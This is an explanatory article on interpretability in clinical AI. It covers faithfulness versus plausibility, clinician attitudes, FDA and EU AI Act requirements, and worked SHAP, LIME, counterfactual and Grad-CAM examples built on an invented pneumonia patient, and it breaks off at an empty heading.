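# Interpretable AI in clinical decision support: explanation, questioning and audit

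## Clinical AI and the kinds of explanation it gives

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations about diagnosis, treatment or prevention. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the late 1950s, when such programs ran on explicit rules. A doctor who doubted the advice could, in principle, look up the rule. Most current systems learn from data instead. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, of which there may be a handful or many billions, until the outputs fit the examples. In the larger models, nobody can tell from those numbers why a patient got a particular answer. Interpretable AI is the research field that tries to recover the reason, or to build models in which it stays visible. People disagree about whether a clinic needs the reason at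 all if the system has done well in trials.

### Two families of clinical AI

A predictive model takes a set of measurements or an image and returns a number or a label, such as a 12% risk of readmission or "fracture". Developers fit it to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. The model then scores new patients, and the hospital often sets a threshold above which a score triggers an alert.

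*From principles to practice* (Liu, Chen and Ko, 2026) describes one such model at Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan, for adults whose blood pressure may drop during dialysis. Every 15 minutes it estimates the risk that systolic pressure will fall below 90 mmHg within the next hour. On test data its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.858, meaning that it flagged 85.8% of the cases in which pressure fell that low and did not flag 85.8% of the cases in which it didn't. The model's threshold is 0.35511, but the hospital rescales the scores so that the threshold appears on the dashboard as 0.50. A nurse could misread 0.50 as an even chance of a drop, and explaining the model's inner workings would not correct that mistake.

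Predictive models that read images make up much of the market. In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) counted 1,430 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorisations of AI devices up to the end of 2025, including 331 in that year. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of authorisations from 2023 to 2025, down from 85.5% in the previous three years. As they point out, authorisation is not adoption, so these figures do not show which devices hospitals use.

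A language model answers in text, which it writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of writing, then to follow instructions. At each step of a reply, it computes how probable each possible next token is, given the conversation so far, and picks from the likely ones. Many clinical products add a search step, in which software finds relevant papers or guidelines and places passages from them in the model's input. Unlike the dialysis model, such a system has no fixed list of inputs and need not produce a score. If the doctor asks for the reason behind the advice, the model generates its reply by the same token-by-token process it used for the advice.

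The best usage figures for this family concern OpenEvidence, a question-answering platform for clinicians. *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, Harvard Medical School's account of a study published in *JAMA* in October 2026, reports that the platform's monthly users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions, particularly about treatment and management, accounted for 51.9% of queries, and diagnosis for 13.9%. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of the same study, adds that between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, were outside the doctor's field. The study did not measure whether the answers were correct, and three of its authors work for the company.

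AI is also widely used outside that one platform, though the headline figures need careful reading. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, found "awareness or use" of AI among 81% of physicians. That figure includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered; 72% had at least one AI tool in their own practice. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. Hospitals have also been building language models into the patient record. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% had done so in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Much of this software writes notes and letters and gives no advice. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US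 Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found documentation tools in nearly two-thirds of hospitals that use Epic, a large supplier of electronic records.

Regulators have much less experience with language models than with image readers. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reported in June that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device built on generative AI, which includes language models. The FDA has asked in a discussion paper how it should evaluate generative devices before they reach the market and monitor them afterwards. Some decision support software falls outside the legal definition of a device, and one condition for this exclusion is that a professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations.

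### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output or kind of output. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can find out why. Many researchers, including Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), call this "explainability". Their opinion paper on language technology, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, is the source of much of the vocabulary below.

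Transparency is broader than explanation, and a system can be quite transparent even if nobody can explain its results. The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts define transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device is clearly communicated to the people concerned. That information covers the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", logic, meaning how it reached a result. A manufacturer could publish a scan reader's training data, error rates and intended use but be unable to publish its logic because nobody knows it. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, lists "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system.

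An inherently interpretable model is one whose actual computation a person can read and check, such as a bedside score that adds fixed points for age, breathing rate and blood pressure. The model itself serves as the explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the prediction, and it leaves the model as opaque as before. It is usually a feature attribution, which scores each input (a lab value, a pixel, a word) by how much it moved the prediction. For an image, the scores form a heat map. The dialysis service shows clinicians attributions from SHAP, a widely used post-hoc method, and Liu and colleagues want the screen to make clear that these describe the model's behaviour, not what causes a patient's blood pressure to fall. Post-hoc methods dominate the research, and over 80% of the studies in a review by Gambetti and colleagues used them. The review covered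 31 studies in which people evaluated explanations in clinical decision support.

The border between inherently interpretable models and post-hoc explanations is less firm than the definitions suggest. Gambetti and colleagues class attention weights as interpretable. These are numbers inside a language model that set how much the processing of one token draws on each of the others, and they are easy to display as a heat map. Jacovi and Goldberg had already used attention as their example of a mechanism that people took to be interpretable until later tests cast doubt on it. They argue that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. That seems right for attention, which is only one part of what a language model computes, though the claim is easier to verify for a points score that fits on a card.

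Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as why the dialysis model raised an alert for this patient at this moment. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across patients, such as which measurements most affect its output. A doctor at the bedside usually wants a local explanation. A global one can mislead there, because an input that matters little on average may decide an unusual case.

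A language model typically gives the doctor an explanation in words. It may write out steps before its answer (stated reasoning, also called chain-of-thought), reply to follow-up questions, or attach sources to its claims. Liu and colleagues argue that for generative tools, explanation often works better as traceability, with each statement linked to a document or record that the user can check. Pan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, sees some value in letting clinicians question a model in dialogue, but warns that a fluent explanation may still be post hoc or incorrect.

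### Faithfulness and plausibility

Pan's warning depends on the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg insist on. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a human reader.

A hypothetical chest X-ray model has learned to answer "pneumonia" when a small marker appears in the corner of the image. It learned this because the hospital that supplied the training images X-rayed its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that prints the marker. One explanation method produces a heat map that highlights the lower right lung, where a radiologist might well look for pneumonia. This map is plausible but unfaithful, because the model relied on the marker. A second method produces a map that highlights the marker. This map looks broken to the radiologist, but it faithfully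 shows the model's bad reasoning, and it is the only one of the two that would lead anyone to stop using the model.

With either map, the model may be right or wrong about whether a particular patient has pneumonia. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as an interpretation's power to convince, regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. A doctor deciding on treatment is in much the same position.

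Asking doctors whether an explanation seems sensible cannot measure its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to improve users' decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model decided.

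Researchers therefore test explanations against the model itself, for example by erasing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests then in use. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Another is that a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that each input contributes independently of the others, which would justify giving each input its own score in a heat map. They do not endorse these assumptions, and they expect any method to fail somewhere, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or group of inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language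 Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still calls measuring faithfulness an open validation problem, because different tests rely on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

Two more terms describe how people use the advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. The risk is greatest when doctors are least able to check, so it is a concern that a large share of OpenEvidence questions come from outside the asker's specialty. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring it takes two rates, the share of correct advice that doctors accept and the share of wrong advice that they reject. If a system is right in 90 cases out of 100, a doctor who accepts all its advice is 90% accurate overall but catches none of the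 10 errors. A plausible explanation can raise the first rate and lower the second.

### An invented patient with pneumonia

Consider an invented patient who arrives at hospital with pneumonia. The patient also has asthma and is breathing rapidly. A predictive model, loosely modelled on one from a real study of pneumonia, estimates the risk of death. Its output depends on which of the two findings it receives:

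| What the model receives about the invented patient | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|
| Neither finding (the model's average prediction) | 10% |
| Asthma only | 4% |
| Rapid breathing only | 18% |
| Asthma and rapid breathing | 8% |

The screen shows 8%, and the clinician asks why.

This is a request for a local explanation. A feature attribution would have to assign each of the two findings a share of the 2-point difference between this patient's prediction and the average. The division is not obvious because the findings do not act independently in this model. Asthma alone lowers the prediction by 6 points and rapid breathing alone raises it by 8, but adding those shifts would give 12%, which is not the model's prediction for this patient.

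The direction of the asthma effect is also strange, since few doctors would expect a chronic lung disease to make pneumonia less deadly. A language model given the chart and the 8% figure could write a smooth paragraph attributing the figure to the patient's age and steady oxygen level, and a busy clinician might well accept it. That explanation would be unfaithful, because the drop from 18% to 8% came from the asthma.

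## What interpretability has to deliver in a clinic

The clinician who asks about the invented patient's 8% must make a treatment decision, perhaps within minutes. Other people may ask about the same number weeks later, and an answer that helps one of them may be useless to another. The word "explainability" tends to obscure these differences. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) note in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* that ethicists, clinicians and computer scientists use the term for various related concepts and share no definition.

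### Four users and their questions

A clinician needs to know whether to follow the system's advice for a particular patient. They may have only seconds to read an explanation in an emergency, and a few minutes on a ward round. For the invented patient, a useful explanation would be that asthma cut the estimate from 18% to 8%. The doctor could then ask whether asthma ought to count as protective, and would probably disregard the 8%. Explanations matter most when the advice conflicts with the doctor's own judgement, because otherwise they have little to change. To test whether such explanations are good enough, researchers would have to measure appropriate reliance with and without them.

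Patients need different information before and after treatment. Before treatment, a patient deciding whether to consent needs to hear what part the software played, how well its advice has worked for similar people and what the alternatives are. This has to fit into an ordinary conversation. Afterwards, a patient who wants to contest a decision needs to know what information about them went into the system and whether correcting it would change the result. An answer within days or weeks may be soon enough. If the invented patient's record listed asthma by mistake, removing the entry would raise the predicted risk from 8% to 18%. The answer is good enough if the patient can spot the wrong entry and the hospital can rerun the model without it.

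Suppose instead that a doctor sends the invented patient home because of the 8%, and the patient dies. The hospital's investigators have weeks to find out which data the model received in this case, which version was running, what appeared on the screen and who saw it. Their answer is good enough if an outsider can reproduce the 8% from the saved material and see what happens when one input changes. With a language model, the hospital would also have to save the full prompt, any passages retrieved by search and the reply, because a rerun may produce different text.

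A developer looking for faults asks more broadly whether asthma lowers the predicted risk for patients in general, and what in the training records caused this. The developer may have months to find out before release, but much less time if the model is already in use. For this purpose, a good explanation leads the developer to a fault that then shows up in new data, for instance from a hospital that treats asthma differently. Developers can tolerate a method that also produces false leads because they can check each lead before anyone acts on it, which a clinician with one patient and one heat map usually can't do.

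### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians are enthusiastic about explanation when researchers ask them about it. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports an early 2025 survey of 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, and interviews with 11. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important. Forty-five (79%) agreed that understanding AI outputs increases trust, while only 27 (47%) agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

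The 32-point gap is too little evidence for Darla and colleagues' suggestion that trust depends on transparency rather than on assumed reliability. One statement is about what would raise trust and the other is about how good AI is now, so a clinician who distrusts AI could agree with the first and reject the second even if no explanation would change their mind. The same number, 45, agreed that overreliance on AI poses risks.

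Trust depended heavily on the patient's condition. Three-quarters of respondents would trust AI for a stable ward patient, but only 47% would for a deteriorating one, and 44% for either a critically ill patient in intensive care or an emergency patient without a clear diagnosis. The pattern was somewhat different in a small exercise in the same study, where five doctors and advanced practice providers talked through a sepsis case. They were sceptical of AI for routine steps such as the first fluids, but more open to it for harder decisions such as the choice of a drug to raise blood pressure. Perhaps clinicians distinguish between how sick the patient is and how difficult the decision is, but five people are too few to establish that.

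The interviews suggest what these clinicians meant by "transparency". Darla and colleagues showed the 11 interviewees pairs of mock alerts that proposed a different intravenous fluid for certain patients with infections. Seven preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the study evidence over a short recommendation, and another two wanted a short message with a link. Eight preferred the alert that did not mention AI, which seems at odds with the unanimous vote for transparency. The alerts in each pair differed in several ways, so these preferences are only loose evidence. Still, a link to evidence about a fluid mainly helps a doctor judge the treatment, and it may not show why the algorithm selected this patient.

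One emergency physician in the study said that a black box "needs to at least make logical sense", which is a demand for plausibility. In the earlier X-ray example, the heat map over the lower right lung would meet that demand, but the faithful map highlighting the printed marker would not.

Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, worked with 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. Participants tried a prototype that showed a patient's risk of viral failure (when treatment no longer controls the virus) alongside a feature attribution. They interpreted the predictions through familiar indicators, but they also said social circumstances were central to their own assessments of risk, and they wanted predictions they could act on. So an explanation limited to the model's inputs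 may leave out what the clinician considers most important.

The prototype was a static mock-up with no model running, and the researchers told participants that the risk levels on the screen were illustrations. Users could judge whether the explanations were readable but could not check whether they were true. Wu and colleagues also suspect that a small design choice, numbering the visits on a chart instead of dating them, lowered the scores for explainability and transparency.

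Clinicians may also want fewer explanations once they know how a tool behaves. Wu and colleagues report that trust is conditional and develops over time, which is consistent with this idea, but nobody in their study used a working system in daily practice. Darla and colleagues found no significant difference in trust for stable patients between respondents who had used AI in clinical work and those who had not (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.23 to 2.69). The interval is wide, so a large effect in either direction remains possible. A proper test would follow the same clinicians for months and record how often they open the explanation.

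The respondents to the Emory survey were volunteers, and several of the researchers were working on the trial whose alert they had adapted for the mock-ups. Larger and more neutral surveys would help with these problems, but they could not show whether clinicians read explanations under pressure, whether the explanations improve decisions or whether they are faithful. Darla and colleagues describe their results as perceived acceptability rather than use or patient outcomes.

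### The dispute over whether explanation is necessary

Whatever clinicians prefer, a clinic might not need explanations if there is other evidence that the system works. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on this question, spanning six years, and found neither a consensus nor a trend over that period.

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case against requiring clinical AI to be interpretable in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). In the passages that Blackman and Veerapen quote, London points out that doctors often don't know how a treatment works, and that rigorous testing has frequently been a better guide than theories about mechanisms. Another author in the review cites acetaminophen, metformin and gastric bypass surgery as examples. By the same standard, a well-tested model needs no explanation. London adds that preferring a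 less accurate model puts patients at risk, so it would be wrong to choose one merely because people can interpret it.

Critics reply that drugs generalise to new settings better than models do. One of them cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that had surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the images ungradable. Blackman and Veerapen answer that this is a problem with the algorithm and its training data, which open reporting of the development process would reveal, and that an explainable model can also fail to generalise. They seem to be right about the Thai case, since it was possible to see that the images were too poor without an explanation of each prediction, and a trial run in that hospital would have exposed the problem.

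A different weakness in the drug comparison looks more serious. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who receive the drug, whereas many tests of predictive models measure only whether the predictions come true. Accurate predictions do not guarantee better care, as another critic in the review argues, partly because people respond to an algorithm's output differently from their own judgement or a colleague's advice. The invented patient shows how accurate predictions can even lead to worse care. Past doctors may have treated patients with asthma sooner and more intensively, so that few died of pneumonia and the model learned to rate their risk as low. Its predictions on old records would then be accurate, but a doctor who gave the invented patient less care because of the 8% would withhold the treatment that had kept the risk low.

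The argument from error detection is strongest here. Accuracy tests on past records would miss the problem. A trial of the model in use might find it, but possibly only after some patients had been harmed. An explanation that named asthma could arouse suspicion on the first day. London can fairly answer that "rigorous testing" should include trials of the model in use. An explanation would still be cheaper and faster than a trial, provided it was faithful to the model.

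In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that current methods are unlikely to supply explanations that support decisions about individual patients. A heat map may show which part of an X-ray influenced the model's output, but not which feature there the model used, and clinicians will tend to assume it was the one they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation, including on data from other institutions, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. Their argument mainly concerns clinicians treating patients, and they accept that developers can use imperfect explanations as leads to investigate. Validation doesn't entirely replace this use, because testers choose which groups and conditions to examine and may not think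 to check asthma until an explanation points to it.

The argument from consent holds that patients cannot agree to a recommendation whose reasons nobody can give. Blackman and Veerapen compare unexplained AI with idiopathic disease (disease without a known cause) and with diagnoses that doctors reach by ruling out everything else. Patients consent to treatment in such cases without knowing the mechanism, so they may only need to understand the likely benefits and harms. This is a good reply about consent, but it is less helpful to a patient who wants to contest a decision, because knowing a system's average benefit won't reveal a mistake in the patient's record.

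Doctors also have to answer for a decision even if they could not examine the reasons for the advice they received. Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors already follow clinical practice guidelines without redoing the research behind them. They also complain that many authors equate using an unexplained system with handing over the decision or consulting nothing else. They do find the case against an unexplained system compelling when it acts on its own. However, a guideline usually sets out its criteria, so a doctor can see when a particular patient falls outside them, whereas a score of 8% alone gives the doctor no criteria to check.

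### The FDA's standard in the United States

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from the American definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not process medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision, and it must enable that professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations and so avoid relying primarily on them. Software that fails any of these criteria is a device, and the FDA may require evidence before the software reaches the market.

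So the fourth criterion, independent review, matters for only some clinical AI. Software that reads medical images fails the first criterion, so it is a device however well its output is explained. Software that advises patients or their carers is also a device, even if its explanations are written for patients.

The FDA reissued its guidance on these criteria on 29 January 2026, three weeks after publishing a revised version. For the fourth criterion, it recommends that the software or its labelling state the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients. Developers should identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show relevant information and flag missing or unexpected data. The FDA also warns against information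 overload and suggests putting the most important information first. These recommendations are not binding, and a developer may enable independent review in another way.

The worked examples are more revealing than the list. In one that passes, software applies practice guidelines to suggest treatments for end-stage kidney disease and shows how the patient's data match the guidelines' criteria. In one that fails, software proposes follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and discloses its purpose and overall performance. The FDA finds this too little for independent review because the doctor cannot tell which information from the record the software considered, whether the results would hold for other groups of patients, or which "key variables" influenced the recommendation.

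The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons independently. It adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. An alert for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, as is software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a similar tool that predicts future events without that short time frame.

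This part of the guidance changed less than it might seem. The 2022 version disqualified software under the third criterion if it supported time-critical decisions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, explains that the agency no longer considers time-criticality under the third criterion but still does under the fourth. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (Covington, 2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the overall approach to time-critical software remains the same and that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. A more practical change concerns software that gives a single recommendation, which normally fails the third criterion. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules for such software if only one option is clinically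 appropriate and the software meets the other requirements.

How the FDA would treat the invented patient's pneumonia score depends largely on when the doctor uses it. The FDA would leave alone a tool that estimates 90-day mortality after a lung transplant to help with planning before the operation. It would regulate one that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements and guides immediate escalation of care. A pneumonia score that helps decide whether a patient goes to intensive care that night seems closer to the second tool, even if it uses only a single reading of the breathing rate. The FDA's position makes sense here, because even a good explanation can't protect the patient if nobody has time to read it.

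### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes another approach and places duties on whole classes of "high-risk" systems. Medical software falls into this class if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Other systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, and that list includes the triage of emergency patients. Five articles bear directly on explanation:

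| Article | What it requires | Application to medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system automatically logs events throughout its lifetime | From 2 August 2028 |
| 13 | Hospitals and other users can interpret the output and use it appropriately; the instructions describe accuracy, limitations and, where applicable, features that help explain outputs | From 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | The people overseeing the system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it | From 2 August 2028 |
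| 26 | The organisation using the system follows the instructions, assigns competent people to oversee it and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | From 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | A person whom a decision significantly and adversely affects can obtain an explanation from the organisation that made it | Only if Annex III also lists the use |

None of the first four duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. The amendment gives late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as the reasons. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

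Some requirements in the table may be reduced before 2028. The European Union also instructed the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, so that the AI Act's requirements can be limited. This power covers Articles 12 to 14, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade body, complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that medical technology remains subject to both sets of rules, and looks to a pending revision of the EU's device regulations for a single regulatory route.

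Article 86 is the closest the Act comes to giving patients a right to an explanation, but the right is narrow. If a hospital used the invented patient's score to triage emergency arrivals, the patient could probably ask for an explanation under Article 86 once the rules for Annex III apply, but not if a ward doctor consulted the same score later. Where the article applies, the hospital must explain only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It could say that a doctor considered a risk score along with the examination and blood tests, without explaining how the software arrived at 8%.

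### Whether the law requires faithfulness

Both standards assume faithful explanations, but neither sets a test for them. The FDA wants doctors to know the variables that "influenced the recommendations", so a list of variables that had no influence would not qualify. The only check it mentions here is usability testing, which it says developers may need in some cases. Usability testing can show whether doctors understand a list of variables, but not whether the list is correct. A paragraph attributing the invented patient's 8% to age and steady oxygen levels might test very well even if the model had relied on other variables.

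The gap hardly matters in the kidney example, where the software applies a guideline and displays how it matches the patient. The doctor reviews the procedure that produced the advice. With a language model, the material the doctor reviews can differ from the process that produced the advice. A developer could attach the full study reports, summarise their strengths and point out the closest match to the patient, as the FDA looks for in a passing example about cancer drugs, but the model might have arrived at its recommendation in some other way. The doctor could still check whether the studies support the advice. That check is valuable and may be all that "independently review the basis" requires, but it would not show a developer or an investigator why the model gave the advice.

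The AI Act leaves a little more room for a stricter reading. Under Article 14, users must be able to "correctly interpret" an output, which a hospital can hardly do from a heat map that misrepresents the model. Yet the Act sets no measure of faithfulness and no minimum score, and Article 13 requires information that helps explain outputs only "where applicable". Technical standards could add a test, and manufacturers would have a reason to adopt it, because a system that conforms to the EU's official standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

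## Explanations added after the prediction

Researchers mostly use a handful of post-hoc methods to find out which variables influenced an opaque model. Gambetti and colleagues report that SHAP is among the most common for hospital records, where its uses include explaining predictions of deaths in intensive care, readmissions and surgical complications. Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps, is popular for X-rays, eye scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. These methods measure how the model's output responds when something changes, rather than recovering a line of reasoning, and the explanation depends heavily on which changes the method makes.

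### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates an opaque model with a much simpler one that only has to match it near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* with a medical example in which a model predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

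The software first makes many copies of the case, each with some randomly chosen inputs removed. It runs the original model on every copy and records the outputs. Then it fits a short weighted sum to those outputs, counting the copies that most resemble the real case more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

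where f is the original model, L measures how badly g matches f around the case x, πₓ sets how fast a copy's influence falls with its distance from x, and Ω penalises complexity. For an image, "removing" an input means greying out a patch of similar neighbouring pixels.

The invented pneumonia patient has only two findings, so there are four possible copies. The model predicts 10% for the copy with neither finding, 4% with asthma alone, 18% with rapid breathing alone and 8% with both. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum starts at 11%, subtracts 8 points for asthma and adds 6 for rapid breathing. That gives 9% for this patient, compared with the model's 8%. If the copy with neither finding is given almost no weight because it least resembles the patient, the sum starts at 14%, subtracts 10 points for asthma and adds 4 for rapid breathing, which gives 8%. The two fits use the same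 patient and model and differ only in the size of the neighbourhood.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation of this type may not exist if the model being explained is strongly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and showing users the result. A clinician who saw a poor fit would at least know to distrust the weights.

### SHAP and the invented patient's 8%

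Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a different route to the same kind of weighted sum. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the payout is the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. The share of input i is

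φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the prediction from adding i to the inputs in S. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The Shapley value of i is therefore the average change in the prediction from adding i, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

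With two inputs there are only two orders:

| Order in which the model receives the findings | Change from asthma | Change from rapid breathing |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma first | 10% to 4%: −6 | 4% to 8%: +4 |
| Rapid breathing first | 18% to 8%: −10 | 10% to 18%: +8 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | −8 | +6 |

Asthma's contribution is the average of 4 − 10 and 8 − 18, which is −8 points. Rapid breathing's is the average of 18 − 10 and 8 − 4, which is +6. Together they account for the 2-point fall from the 10% average to this patient's 8%.

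Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores of this kind satisfies three conditions. First, the scores must add up to the prediction. Second, an absent input must score zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its score must not fall. LIME's usual settings break the first or third condition, as the 9% above illustrates.

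The chart would show the clinician a starting point of 10%, a bar of −8 for asthma and a bar of +6 for rapid breathing. That is enough to make the clinician suspicious of the predicted 8%.

Deleting asthma from the record would raise the prediction by 10 points, to 18%, not by the 8 points that the chart's −8 might suggest. The chart also doesn't show how the two findings interact. A different model that predicted 2% for asthma alone and 16% for rapid breathing alone would produce the same bars, but deleting asthma would raise its prediction to 16%.

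The chart cannot show why asthma lowers the model's predicted risk. Past patients with asthma may have received more intensive care, asthma may have been recorded more carefully in people who were less ill, or it could even have a real protective effect. The bars would be the same in all three cases because SHAP uses only the model's inputs and outputs. To find the reason, someone has to check how doctors treated the patients in the training records, and the model's inputs may not include that treatment.

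With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the scores from a sample. Most models also cannot run with an input missing. Lundberg and Lee define a missing input's effect using the average prediction given the known inputs. The usual shortcut is to fill the gap with values from other patients, as if the inputs were independent. Hospital measurements rarely are, so the software might pair one patient's normal breathing rate with another's dangerously low oxygen level. The explanation would then rest partly on predictions for patients who are very unlikely to exist.

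### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names the smallest change to the input that would have altered the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations to help people affected by automated decisions understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. The software finds the change by searching for the altered copy of the case that is closest to the original but produces a different result.

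Suppose further that the hospital calls a specialist for any pneumonia score of 15% or more. The hypothetical patient's score is 8%, so the hospital does not call one. Removing rapid breathing from the record would lower the score to 4%, still below the threshold, but removing asthma would raise it to 18%. The counterfactual explanation is that the patient would have seen a specialist if the record had not listed asthma. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it once more without asthma, which is an advantage over a Shapley value.

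The same method can be absurd as medical advice. Another invented patient has rapid breathing but no asthma, and scores 18%. If the breathing rate stays the same, the only single change in this example that brings the score below 15% is adding asthma, which would not make the patient any safer. A counterfactual describes the model's behaviour, and it supports a treatment decision only if the model has captured a cause. Finding the smallest change also requires someone to decide whether deleting a diagnosis is a bigger change than slowing the breathing by five breaths a minute, and a different decision may yield a different explanation.

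### Heat maps for images

An image has too many pixels to test the effect of removing every combination of them. The simplest heat map, usually called a saliency map, instead uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The software calculates this for all pixels by working backwards through the network. Raw gradient maps tend to look noisy, so researchers have developed variants. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while working backwards, which leaves crisp outlines. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

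*Grad-CAM* (2016) starts from a deeper layer. Many image models are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the picture in successive layers. The last of these layers holds a stack of coarse grids, and each grid marks where some learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the score for a diagnosis y responds to each grid Aₖ and averages that response over the grid's Z cells:

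αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together, sets any negative totals to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image. The grids are coarse, so the map is too. A small nodule may take up less than one cell, in which case the highlighted area will include some of the tissue around it.

### Early tests of the methods

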